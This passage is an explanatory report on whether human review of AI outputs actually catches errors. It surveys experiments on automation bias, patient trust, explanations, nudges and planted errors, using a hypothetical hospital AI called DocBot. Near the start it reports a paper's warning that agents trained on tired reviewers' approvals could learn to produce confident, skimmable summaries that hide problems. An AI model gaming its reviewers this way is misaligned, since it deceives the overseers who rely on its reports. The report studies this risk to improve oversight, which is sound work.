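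Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make agents worse. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat those approvals as signs of good work, agents will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then be even less likely to notice problems. The paper presents this as a risk and documents no case of it happening.

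The evidence for the whole argument is incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research about automation, users' own accounts of losing concentration, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of this directly measures whether people who use agents for years catch fewer of their errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment got worse within a single session, but that looks like fatigue, which a break might cure, while lost expertise would take much longer to rebuild.

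The programming experiment supports one part of the argument, that more skilled people fix more errors. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better or worse than those who seldom did. This gives no sign that using agents erodes skill, but a comparison of 36 people at one point in time could easily miss such an effect.

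One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The programmers did improve quickly after the researchers showed them their results, which suggests that people can adapt. But the programmers were shown that they had missed something, while users of agents often find that out much later, if at all.

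Mitchell and colleagues respond to another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these can help, but point out that people seldom read them closely and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Results from Shi and colleagues give this reply some support, because people repeated more of Sonnet's mistakes even though it gave reasons for its suggestions.

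Some people also expect review to become unnecessary as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this to be achievable, and that a common alignment method relies on people's ratings of AI outputs. If raters cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, the training will reward both. Developers would then need an independent way to check the ratings before treating them as evidence that an agent had done its job.

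## Whether a human's presence raises acceptance, and whether the acceptance is deserved

Even if reviewers miss most of an AI's mistakes, their presence may make other people more willing to accept the AI. At BetterTogether, those people could be the doctors, the patients or the wider public. The doctors use DocBot and can change its plans. The patients are treated according to those plans but control neither DocBot nor the doctors. Other residents of the town may never need treatment but may still have views on whether hospitals should use AI.

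Evidence about one of these groups may not apply to the others. For example, a doctor may like an AI tool better if she can overrule it, while her patients may trust her less for using it at all.

### Users who can change a forecast

People often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be less averse if they could change the algorithm's output. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

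When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose to use the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust them, the share was 71% whether the limit was 10 percentiles or 5, and 68% when the limit was 2.

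A limit of 2 percentiles leaves little room to correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles. Participants who chose the model under this limit changed its forecasts by an average of only 1.3 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but not necessarily much. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

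The option to adjust also made forecasts more accurate, because people who rejected the model fell back on their own forecasts, which were worse. This gain is not evidence that the adjustments improved the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but think allowing adjustments can still be worthwhile if it persuades people to use the algorithm.

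People may also want control over a system they already trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose in 392 trials whether to hand a task to an AI completely, check its work or reject its help. They kept control by checking or rejecting in 79% of the trials where they reported high trust. A hospital should therefore not assume that doctors will stop wanting an override once they trust DocBot.

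### An experiment that measured acceptance and accuracy together

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same forecasting task to measure the effects on both acceptance and errors in one experiment. They recruited 292 people through two universities in Zurich. The participants' average age was 24, and 54% were students at ETH Zurich, a leading technical university.

Before each block of five forecasts, participants chose whether to receive estimates from the statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers also selected human estimates that were within 2 percentiles of the model's, so neither source gave noticeably better advice. They randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimates unchanged and 184 to a group that could adjust them.

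| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the human source | 66% | about 73% |
| Average error of final forecasts (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Average confidence in their forecasts (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |

People who could adjust the estimates were more willing to choose the model and more confident in their forecasts, although those forecasts were slightly less accurate. They reviewed actively, changing 63% of the estimates. They changed the model's estimates about as often as the human ones, but by smaller amounts, which the researchers interpret as automation bias.

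Participants were also no better at correcting large errors. Sele and Chugunova classed an estimate as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the student's true rank, which covered about a quarter of the estimates. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they made a change, it averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. The researchers conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an "emergency brake".

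That failure is not very surprising, because participants saw the same facts about each student as the model did and had no obvious way to tell which estimates were far from the truth. If a student with an unpromising profile had done brilliantly, the profile would have misled the participant as well as the model. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had other information, as does a doctor who can examine the patient. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers without extra information cannot pick out a system's worst errors, but we can conclude little from it about reviewers who have such information.

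The participants were also in Switzerland, predicting the results of American pupils. They presumably knew little about the American school system, and they received no feedback. Experts might have adjusted the estimates more skilfully, but they might also have relied on them less, as Sele and Chugunova point out, and done worse as a result.

Both main effects are small. The option to adjust shifted about one choice in 14 towards the model and increased the average error by about 3%. If adjusting had no effect on accuracy, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

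The increase of 7 percentage points also measures only how much the option to adjust estimates made people favor the model over another person's advice, which is narrower than willingness to use AI. Everyone had to choose between the two sources, and those who could adjust the model's estimates could also adjust the human ones. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgment, which may be why the option to adjust had a much larger effect.

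The choice of alternative also explains why the option to adjust improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in the other. In Zurich, people who avoided the model received advice that was just as good, so greater use of the model could not improve accuracy, and any effect had to come from the adjustments.

Even if its doctors make more errors than DocBot, a hospital could gain overall by letting them override it. Suppose that doctors alone get 200 plans in 1,000 wrong, DocBot alone gets 100 wrong, and doctors who use DocBot with an override get 120 wrong. If the override increased the share of doctors using DocBot from 32% to 76%, as in the first American experiment, the hospital's wrong plans would fall from 168 per 1,000 to about 139. If it increased the share only from 66% to 73%, they would rise from 134 to about 142. An override that adds some errors to DocBot's plans can therefore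 help or harm patients overall, depending on how many doctors would refuse to use DocBot without it.

*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, says the balance is likely to depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is and whether the reviewer can understand the information the system used.

### Patients and the wider public

Patients can't override the AI themselves, so a doctor's involvement has to reassure them in some other way. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested whether it does. They showed people four short online exchanges, each with a medical question and an answer, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (a fear of situations that are hard to escape). Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers attributed them to a physician, an AI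 or an AI working with a physician.

In the first experiment, with 1,050 people from many countries, participants rated the answers as more reliable and more empathetic if they thought a physician had written them. The difference was a little under 0.3 standard deviations on each measure. Participants rated answers with the mixed label no higher than answers with the AI label on either measure. The labels did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand.

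A second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice under either label that mentioned AI than under the physician label. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 23% did so under the mixed label, 19% under the physician label and 19% under the AI label. These differences could be due to chance.

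Only the mixed label was accurate, because the researchers had generated the answers with ChatGPT and a physician had checked and edited them. Participants therefore rated the answers lower when correctly told that a physician had overseen the AI than when wrongly told that a physician had worked alone.

People in this experiment preferred a physician to an AI, but they did not rate the AI higher when a physician supervised it. The second result counts against the claim that a human's involvement makes people more willing to adopt AI. In-Mind nevertheless cites the experiment in support of that claim and describes the evidence for it as "strong".

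Other studies give more support to the idea that a human's presence raises acceptance. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,000 American adults and found that they were more likely to trust and choose medical AI in scenarios where a clinician was present. Better performance, official approval and representative data had the same effect. Another survey experiment, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, lists oversight by health professionals among the four facts that most influenced patients' willingness to use an AI device. *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis*, a systematic review, found that human involvement affected patients' acceptance more consistently than any other factor.

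One possible explanation for the conflict is that people respond to the roles of the doctor and the AI. According to the imaging review, patients accepted AI most readily as a tool to help clinicians. The mixed label in the experiment by Reis and colleagues described something closer to the reverse, a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised. Reis and colleagues also mention a study in which people trusted the combination more after an assurance that humans would keep the power to decide. If this explanation is right, BetterTogether could win more acceptance by saying "your doctor decides, with help from DocBot" than by saying "DocBot decides, and your doctor checks", even if the doctors did the same work.

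The result also depends on what people compare the combination with. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned any use of AI. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description did not mention AI, 3.32 when it said the physician used AI for administrative work, and 3.16 when it said the physician used AI for diagnosis. A hospital that adds doctors to an automated service may therefore gain some trust, but one that adds DocBot to an ordinary clinic may lose some, and BetterTogether's patients have probably experienced the second change.

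*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people found advice more credible if they thought a nurse had given it, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. A doctor's name may therefore do little to persuade patients to accept a correct but surprising plan.

Aoki's Japanese experiment on nursing care also found that members of the wider public trusted AI more when told that a human was still involved in the decision. The article's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, uses the word "assurance" for this. Laux describes it as an effect on initial trust. The assurance may have less influence on someone who later sees the human miss the system's mistakes.

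The participants in Zurich also supported human oversight in principle. They rated how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 for never to 100 for always. The average answer was 75, and more than 30% answered 100. The participants were mostly young and viewed algorithms favourably, so a less technical group might have supported oversight even more strongly.

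But people who want a human involved may not see the result as fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research suggesting that human oversight alone may not be enough to make a decision seem fair.

### What people expect from a reviewer

Whether patients' trust in BetterTogether is warranted depends on what they expect its doctors to do. Many presumably expect the doctors to catch mistakes. In *Patients' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care*, patients in focus groups called human supervision a prerequisite for using AI, and one wanted "someone who checks what the AI has done". The participants could not follow how an AI reached its decisions, and they thought physicians could better judge whether a result suited a particular patient.

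This trust is warranted if the doctors correct more plans than they make worse, or at least prevent more harm than they cause. Patients have little reason to assume that they do, given the experiments in which the AI outperformed the experts. They have better reason to believe that a doctor can judge what suits them, provided she has met them or read their notes and knows something DocBot does not.

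Patients may also expect empathy. Participants in the experiments by Reis and colleagues found the same words more empathetic when they thought a physician had written them. The mixed label did not have this effect, perhaps because people expect little warmth from someone who edits a machine's reply. Patients can reasonably hope for empathy from a doctor who talks to them about their treatment, but a doctor who approves plans in a back office cannot provide it.

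Some people may worry that AI will ignore what is particular about them, which psychologists call "uniqueness neglect". Reis and colleagues suggest that explaining how the system uses a patient's personal information could help. If so, a hospital could increase acceptance without involving a human reviewer, and the trust would be warranted as long as the explanation was true.

Others value having someone to persuade. Their trust is warranted if the doctor has the authority to change a plan and is willing to listen, but a doctor who is easily persuaded can also make treatment worse. Suppose a patient dislikes a correct plan because it involves surgery, and talks his doctor into prescribing tablets instead. He gets what he hoped for from human involvement, but the hospital's false override rate rises. The same openness would help a patient who objected because DocBot had missed an allergy.

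Patients can also hold a doctor responsible. This can help after a mistake if she actually had the power to prevent it. Holding her responsible makes mistakes less likely only if the prospect of blame leads her to check more carefully. She might instead follow DocBot more closely, because an error she made by following it would be easier to defend than one she made by overruling it.

Finally, a doctor is familiar. In-Mind compares a purely symbolic reviewer to the picture of a credit card that a smartphone shows during a payment. The picture may put the customer at ease, but it does not make the payment safer. Familiarity likewise gives patients no reason to expect better plans or a fair hearing, although the comfort is harmless if they understand what the doctor does and does not do. This reason may also weaken as people get used to AI, in which case older surveys will overstate how much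 a human's presence matters.

Feeling in control can itself give users misplaced confidence. In Zurich, people who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their forecasts, even though their adjustments had made the forecasts slightly worse. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, describes similar findings from privacy research, where people sometimes agreed to share more data when companies told them more about how it would be used and gave them more control over it. Irlenbusch asks whether they understood the consequences better or whether the appearance of control had merely reassured them.

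### Whether acceptance depends on how well the review works

Irlenbusch argues that researchers cannot tell from use or acceptance alone whether people rely on AI appropriately. Researchers also need to know how well the system works, and whether people would trust it less if it worked less well.

The American forecasting experiments hint that users may not respond this way. About as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, although the smaller limit left them much less able to correct a bad forecast. But the smaller limit also left them less able to spoil a good one, and nobody had told them whether adjusting would help. They might still have responded to evidence about how the limit affected accuracy.

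Patients seem to care about accuracy and about the reviewer's powers. The adults surveyed by Bracic and colleagues were more willing to choose medical AI if it performed better, so they might also respond to information about the clinician's performance. In *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Among Saudi Adults*, people who strongly preferred supervised AI also thought it important that a physician could override the system when the two disagreed, which suggests they wanted more than a human's presence. But a physician who can override a diagnosis may not be good at judging when to do so.

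*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* suggests that information about oversight can make patients less likely to feel they need a second opinion. This saves time if the first doctor has checked the plan properly. But if patients assume that any reviewer is effective, the hospital's promise of a human review may also discourage them from getting a second opinion when they need one because the first doctor signed the plan without reading it.

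People could also want a human reviewer even though they know that reviewers make decisions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova say that their participants may have been unaware that the adjustments reduced accuracy, or willing to give up some accuracy to keep a human involved. The participants never learned how accurate their forecasts were, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone who knowingly accepts a few more errors in return for a hearing, or because she objects to being judged by a machine, understands what she is getting.

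To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary the reviewer's presence separately from what they tell people about the reviewer's effect. They could randomly assign people to read one of six descriptions of a hospital that uses DocBot:

| Description of the hospital | Wrong plans per 1,000 that patients receive |
|---|---|
| DocBot alone | 100 |
| An improved DocBot alone | 60 |
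| DocBot with a doctor who reviews every plan, effect not stated | not stated |
| DocBot with a doctor whose review leaves the number of errors unchanged | 100 |
| DocBot with a doctor whose review prevents 40 errors on balance | 60 |
| DocBot with a doctor whose review adds 40 errors on balance | 140 |

Everyone would learn that the original DocBot gets 100 plans in 1,000 wrong, and would then say how willing they were to be treated at the hospital. If people cared only about errors, they would be equally willing to be treated at an automated hospital and one with a doctor whenever both got 100 plans wrong. If they preferred the hospital with the doctor, that would show that her presence matters for some other reason.

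Suppose people were much more willing to accept an AI's plans when researchers didn't say how a reviewing doctor affected errors than when they said she made no difference. Much of the appeal of the usual assurance that "a doctor reviews every plan" would then come from people assuming that she catches mistakes. If people were still very willing when they knew she added errors, critics could fairly say that her presence wins acceptance regardless of its effect on errors.

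People might still have this preference because they expect the doctor to do something useful, so the researchers should also vary whether she will explain the plan and whether she can change it if the patient objects. People who want her only when she can do these things want something that a hospital could provide or fail to provide. Those who want her even when they know she can do neither presumably prefer what is familiar or believe that being treated by a person matters in itself.

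A search found no such experiment, though one may exist. The study by Bracic and colleagues comes closest because it varied both the AI's performance and the clinician's presence, but its reported results do not cover how well the clinician corrects the AI. An earlier experiment with a similar design, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), told some people that an algorithm made the final decision and others that its decision was then considered case by case. It also varied what people learned about the algorithm's error rates for different demographic groups, but it did not tell them how well the human corrected those errors. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 plan for a study of Romanian adults, would test how people's views of facial surgery change as AI takes on a larger role. The study may show how much human involvement people want, but it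 would need to include information about how well surgeons correct the AI to show whether people want that involvement because of its results.

The missing experiment would not need an unusually large sample. Reis and colleagues had 410 people in each group of their second study, enough to detect fairly small differences. Six groups of that size would total 2,460 people, fewer than Bracic and colleagues surveyed, although varying the explanation and authority as well would require more. The researchers would also have to check that participants understood the descriptions, because in the study by Reis and colleagues, 137 people could not correctly say afterwards whether the advice had come from a doctor, an AI or both.

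## Whether training, design and testing can make review effective

BetterTogether can give its patients better reasons to trust its doctors by making their review of DocBot more effective. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a reviewer has to meet, on the assumption that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk:

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects enough to avert the harm.
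- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and then do it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

In this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and a reviewer who also has good intentions is effective.

### How review fails when a condition is missing

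The EDPS describes a case from Poland in which reviewers had little causal power in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much help each got. Advisers could officially override it, but they had too much work and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to make a difference.

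Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges have the authority to reject its scores, but that authority is of little use if they don't know what the scores mean. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them without question.

The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg lacked self-control. She was watching a television show on her phone, and American investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was supervising the car. Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor's job can be so dull that a normal person cannot help losing concentration. If so, hiring a more conscientious driver might not be enough.

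The EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example of the wrong intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records, and often sent them a debt notice if the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices and could in theory have stopped the incorrect ones. But their managers cared more about the number of notices sent than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

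Reviewers may also put their employer's interests ahead of fairness even when they have no target to meet. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was not. According to the EDPS, they were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. Teaching such reviewers to recognise unfair outputs would probably change little unless their employer also wanted them to act on them.

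The four conditions help an organisation find out what is wrong with its oversight. A stop button will not help a doctor who cannot recognise a bad plan, and a course on DocBot's weaknesses will not help one whose manager forbids overrides. But Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. The Greek teachers could change the grade and had a list of the student's correct answers, yet many kept it close to the original. So even if a hospital's doctors seem to meet all four conditions, it has to test whether they catch errors.

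### Whether explanations help

Explanations are meant to improve epistemic access by showing the reviewer why the AI reached its conclusion. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment on this led by Maria De-Arteaga, who also led the hotline study. An AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted job-relevant words, some saw explanations that highlighted gender-related words, and others saw no explanation.

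Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender. Those overrides were no more accurate than the ones made by people who saw job-related words. Neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate than having no explanation.

The explanations seem to have changed how suspicious people were without helping them judge which predictions were wrong. Participants who saw job-related words highlighted often assumed that the AI had no gender bias, but a system can highlight sensible words and still treat women and men differently. An AI's maker could therefore make reviewers less likely to object by choosing which words to highlight.

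Other studies of explanations have produced mixed results. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software and were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-understand explanation. But the EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, particularly when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had a reason to care about the result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

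These results may differ because some explanations make an answer easier to check, while others only make it sound more plausible. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, which is consistent with this idea but does not prove it.

The reviewer's expertise also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, summarises a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Orson Xu and his colleagues asked nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, to diagnose skin conditions with an AI that explained itself in plain language. Explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a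 wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

If those figures are percentage points, the laypeople would gain on average as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. But they would still be worse at catching its mistakes, which is the reviewer's job.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

A nudge changes how a choice is presented to steer people without restricting their options. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had received training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, much as in the earlier trial in Pakistan.

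Only the treatment group saw the nudge, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating (red, amber or green) of each recommendation's accuracy. Each rating was the average judgment of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the answers.

The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the interval is wide enough that the true benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points. If the errors lowered scores by about as much in this trial, the nudge recovered roughly half the loss. This comparison is only rough, because the two trials used different physicians.

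This is the best evidence here that a change in design can help expert reviewers. But the score combines the three cases with sound advice and the three with errors, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers caught errors. The trial also tested the nudge's traffic light and benchmark figure together, so it can't separate their effects. The light probably matters more, because only the light differs between good and bad advice.

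The traffic light also shifts some error detection from the physician to three other AI systems. A hospital would want to know how well those systems detect errors on their own. If they reliably recognise bad advice, the hospital could withhold it instead of showing it with a warning. But they may give a green light to the mistakes a physician most needs to question if they tend to miss the same errors as ChatGPT. This is a realistic danger, because Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two leading models overlapped more with each other than with people's errors.

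### Whether to judge before seeing the AI's advice

Many researchers recommend that reviewers decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues describe the AI's answer as an anchor. For example, a judge who first sees that software has rated a defendant as high-risk becomes more likely to notice facts that agree with the rating.

Xu's study supports part of this argument. According to Columbia DBMI, people deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did too, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. Columbia gives no figure for the size of the effect.

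By contrast, answering first brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Columbia's finding is about deference and the heart-sound result is about accuracy. Someone who defers less will reject more of the AI's wrong answers but may also reject more of its right ones.

Suppose that a doctor who sees DocBot's plan first accepts 60% of wrong plans and spoils 5% of correct ones. When she writes her own plan first, she accepts only 50% of wrong plans but spoils 10% of correct ones. She defers less in the second case, whatever DocBot's accuracy, but the number of wrong plans per 1,000 depends on it:

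| DocBot's accuracy | Doctor sees DocBot's plan first | Doctor writes her own plan first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 270 | 260 |
| 90% | 105 | 140 |

With these figures, judging first reduces errors only if DocBot is right less than two-thirds of the time.

The difference may have other causes. An independent answer helps only if the reviewer is willing to keep it, and some participants in the heart-sound experiment gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. That experiment also had only 48 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its AI gave a classification without a fluent argument, whereas explanations had the strongest effect on Xu's physicians.

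Judging first also takes time, and Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it makes them think before they decide. Judging first makes most sense where missing an error is much worse than spoiling a correct output, or where the reviewer has information the AI lacks.

The same problem arises when two people review an output. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks from parallel ones. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and can examine the reasons for it. In a parallel check, neither reviewer sees the other's decision, so the first cannot influence the second, and the check is more likely to reveal a mistake that the first reviewer made by following the AI.

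### Training and planted errors

Training can teach reviewers how a system works. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS both suggest that it should also show them the system's failures. They cite a 2008 study in which people supervised a simulated industrial process with an automated diagnostic aid. Exposure to the aid's mistakes during training reduced over-reliance. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers also fixed far more hidden defects after they learned which ones they had missed.

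General instruction is less reliable. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their 20 hours of training on language models. Green accepts that training can reduce some forms of automation bias but cites research concluding that it cannot eliminate them. Reviewers must also know what to do after they notice a failure. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots had not learned to fly by hand in such conditions, and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

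An organisation can extend this kind of training into everyday work by planting errors for reviewers to catch. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into the X-ray images that security staff screen. Staff do not know when one will appear, and they learn immediately whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends the method to keep reviewers alert, but reports no trial results showing how much it improves detection.

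BetterTogether could also use planted errors to estimate how many mistakes its doctors miss, which it cannot learn from its ordinary records. With about 100 planted errors, the hospital could estimate the doctors' overall catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. If it had 20 doctors, each would need to see only five. That is far too few to judge an individual doctor, so the hospital should not use the results to decide promotions.

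The software must remove each planted plan before it can affect a patient. The planted errors must also resemble DocBot's real ones, because doctors who catch every impossible dose may still miss a plausible treatment for the wrong disease. Planted errors may also make doctors so suspicious that they spoil more correct plans, so the hospital should measure that too.

Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions can make them more careful, but it can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output through because she cannot easily justify rejecting it. BetterTogether could reduce this problem by also asking doctors to justify a random selection of the plans they approve.

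### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

A hospital could ask doctors to review only the plans most likely to be wrong, instead of trying to make them better at reviewing every plan. Suppose DocBot rates 800 of 1,000 plans as high-confidence, and 20 of those are wrong. It rates the other 200 as low-confidence, and 80 of those are wrong. In each group, the doctors catch half of the wrong plans and spoil 5% of the correct ones.

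| | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident plans (800) | 20 | 10 | 39 | 49 |
| Uncertain plans (200) | 80 | 40 | 6 | 46 |

If the doctors review only the uncertain plans instead of every plan, the number that end up wrong falls from 95 to 66, and the doctors have four-fifths fewer plans to read. They do better with the same skill because errors are more common among the uncertain plans and there are fewer good plans to spoil.

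Sterz and colleagues describe research on a method of this kind, called conformal prediction. For each case, the software produces a set of possible answers that will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software decides when the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses when it contains several. On some tasks, people and software together were more accurate when people had to choose from the set.

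That is encouraging, but the method depends on the software identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong. The 95% guarantee holds only on average and only while new cases resemble those used to calibrate the software, so it can fail when the mix of patients changes. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, software that chose between human and AI answers by comparing their confidence did slightly worse than always using the better source. Doctors may also find DocBot's uncertain cases difficult, and would then correct fewer than 40 of the 80 mistakes.

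Selective review leaves DocBot's 20 confident mistakes uncorrected. The hospital could check a random sample of confident plans to learn about them. The EDPS warns that such sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't help people whose cases nobody selects. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

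### Problems that appear only across many cases

Some faults are almost invisible in a single case, however good the reviewer is. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people use it. A developer notices that accuracy is falling and retrains the model.
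- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to insist on retraining.

One pattern they have in mind is drift, a gradual change in a system's performance, for example because it now sees different patients from those in its training data. Suppose DocBot's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A doctor who reviews 20 plans a week would see three wrong plans a week on average instead of two. But even at 90% accuracy, about a third of her weeks would include three or more wrong plans, and she would not notice every mistake. A colleague who followed up 1,000 plans would find about 150 errors instead of 100, a rise very unlikely to be due to chance.

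Bias can be equally hard to see from a small number of decisions. In the hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the maker's minimum selection rate for each group is 80% of the most successful group's rate. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the minimum, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men would be very unlikely to result from chance.

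People at different layers of oversight have to tell each other what they find. A radiologist may notice that the AI keeps missing the same kind of bleeding and correct each report, but other hospitals will keep getting the same error unless she tells someone who can fix it. A clinical safety officer can check whether other doctors have seen it too, and a committee can stop the AI from being used for the patients affected.

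More layers of oversight can also leave everyone thinking that someone else is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found this risk between two people assigned to oversee it. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be impossible for some systems of many interacting AI agents, and that these systems may need limits, set before deployment, on what they can do.

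### Requiring evidence before adoption

Green thinks better training and design may improve human review, but he does not want governments to rely on that. He proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm, and any accompanying human oversight, before adopting it. He assumes the oversight will not work unless the agency can show otherwise.

The agency would first have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, he considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

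| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it would also need evidence that this improves decisions. Green suggests starting with inexpensive experiments on members of the public to find obvious problems, then testing the people who would do the job. The agency would keep monitoring their decisions after adoption, for instance to see whether overrides differed by race.

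The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Green's proposal would make it harder for leaders to blame an official when an algorithm fails, because they would already have had to show that officials could oversee it.

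Green's proposal addresses the main objection to existing policies, that they assume reviewers are effective. But an experiment before adoption can only predict how people will behave later, when they are tired, used to the system and working under different managers. An elected council may also approve a popular algorithm despite poor evidence. The proposal therefore depends as much on later monitoring as on initial approval.

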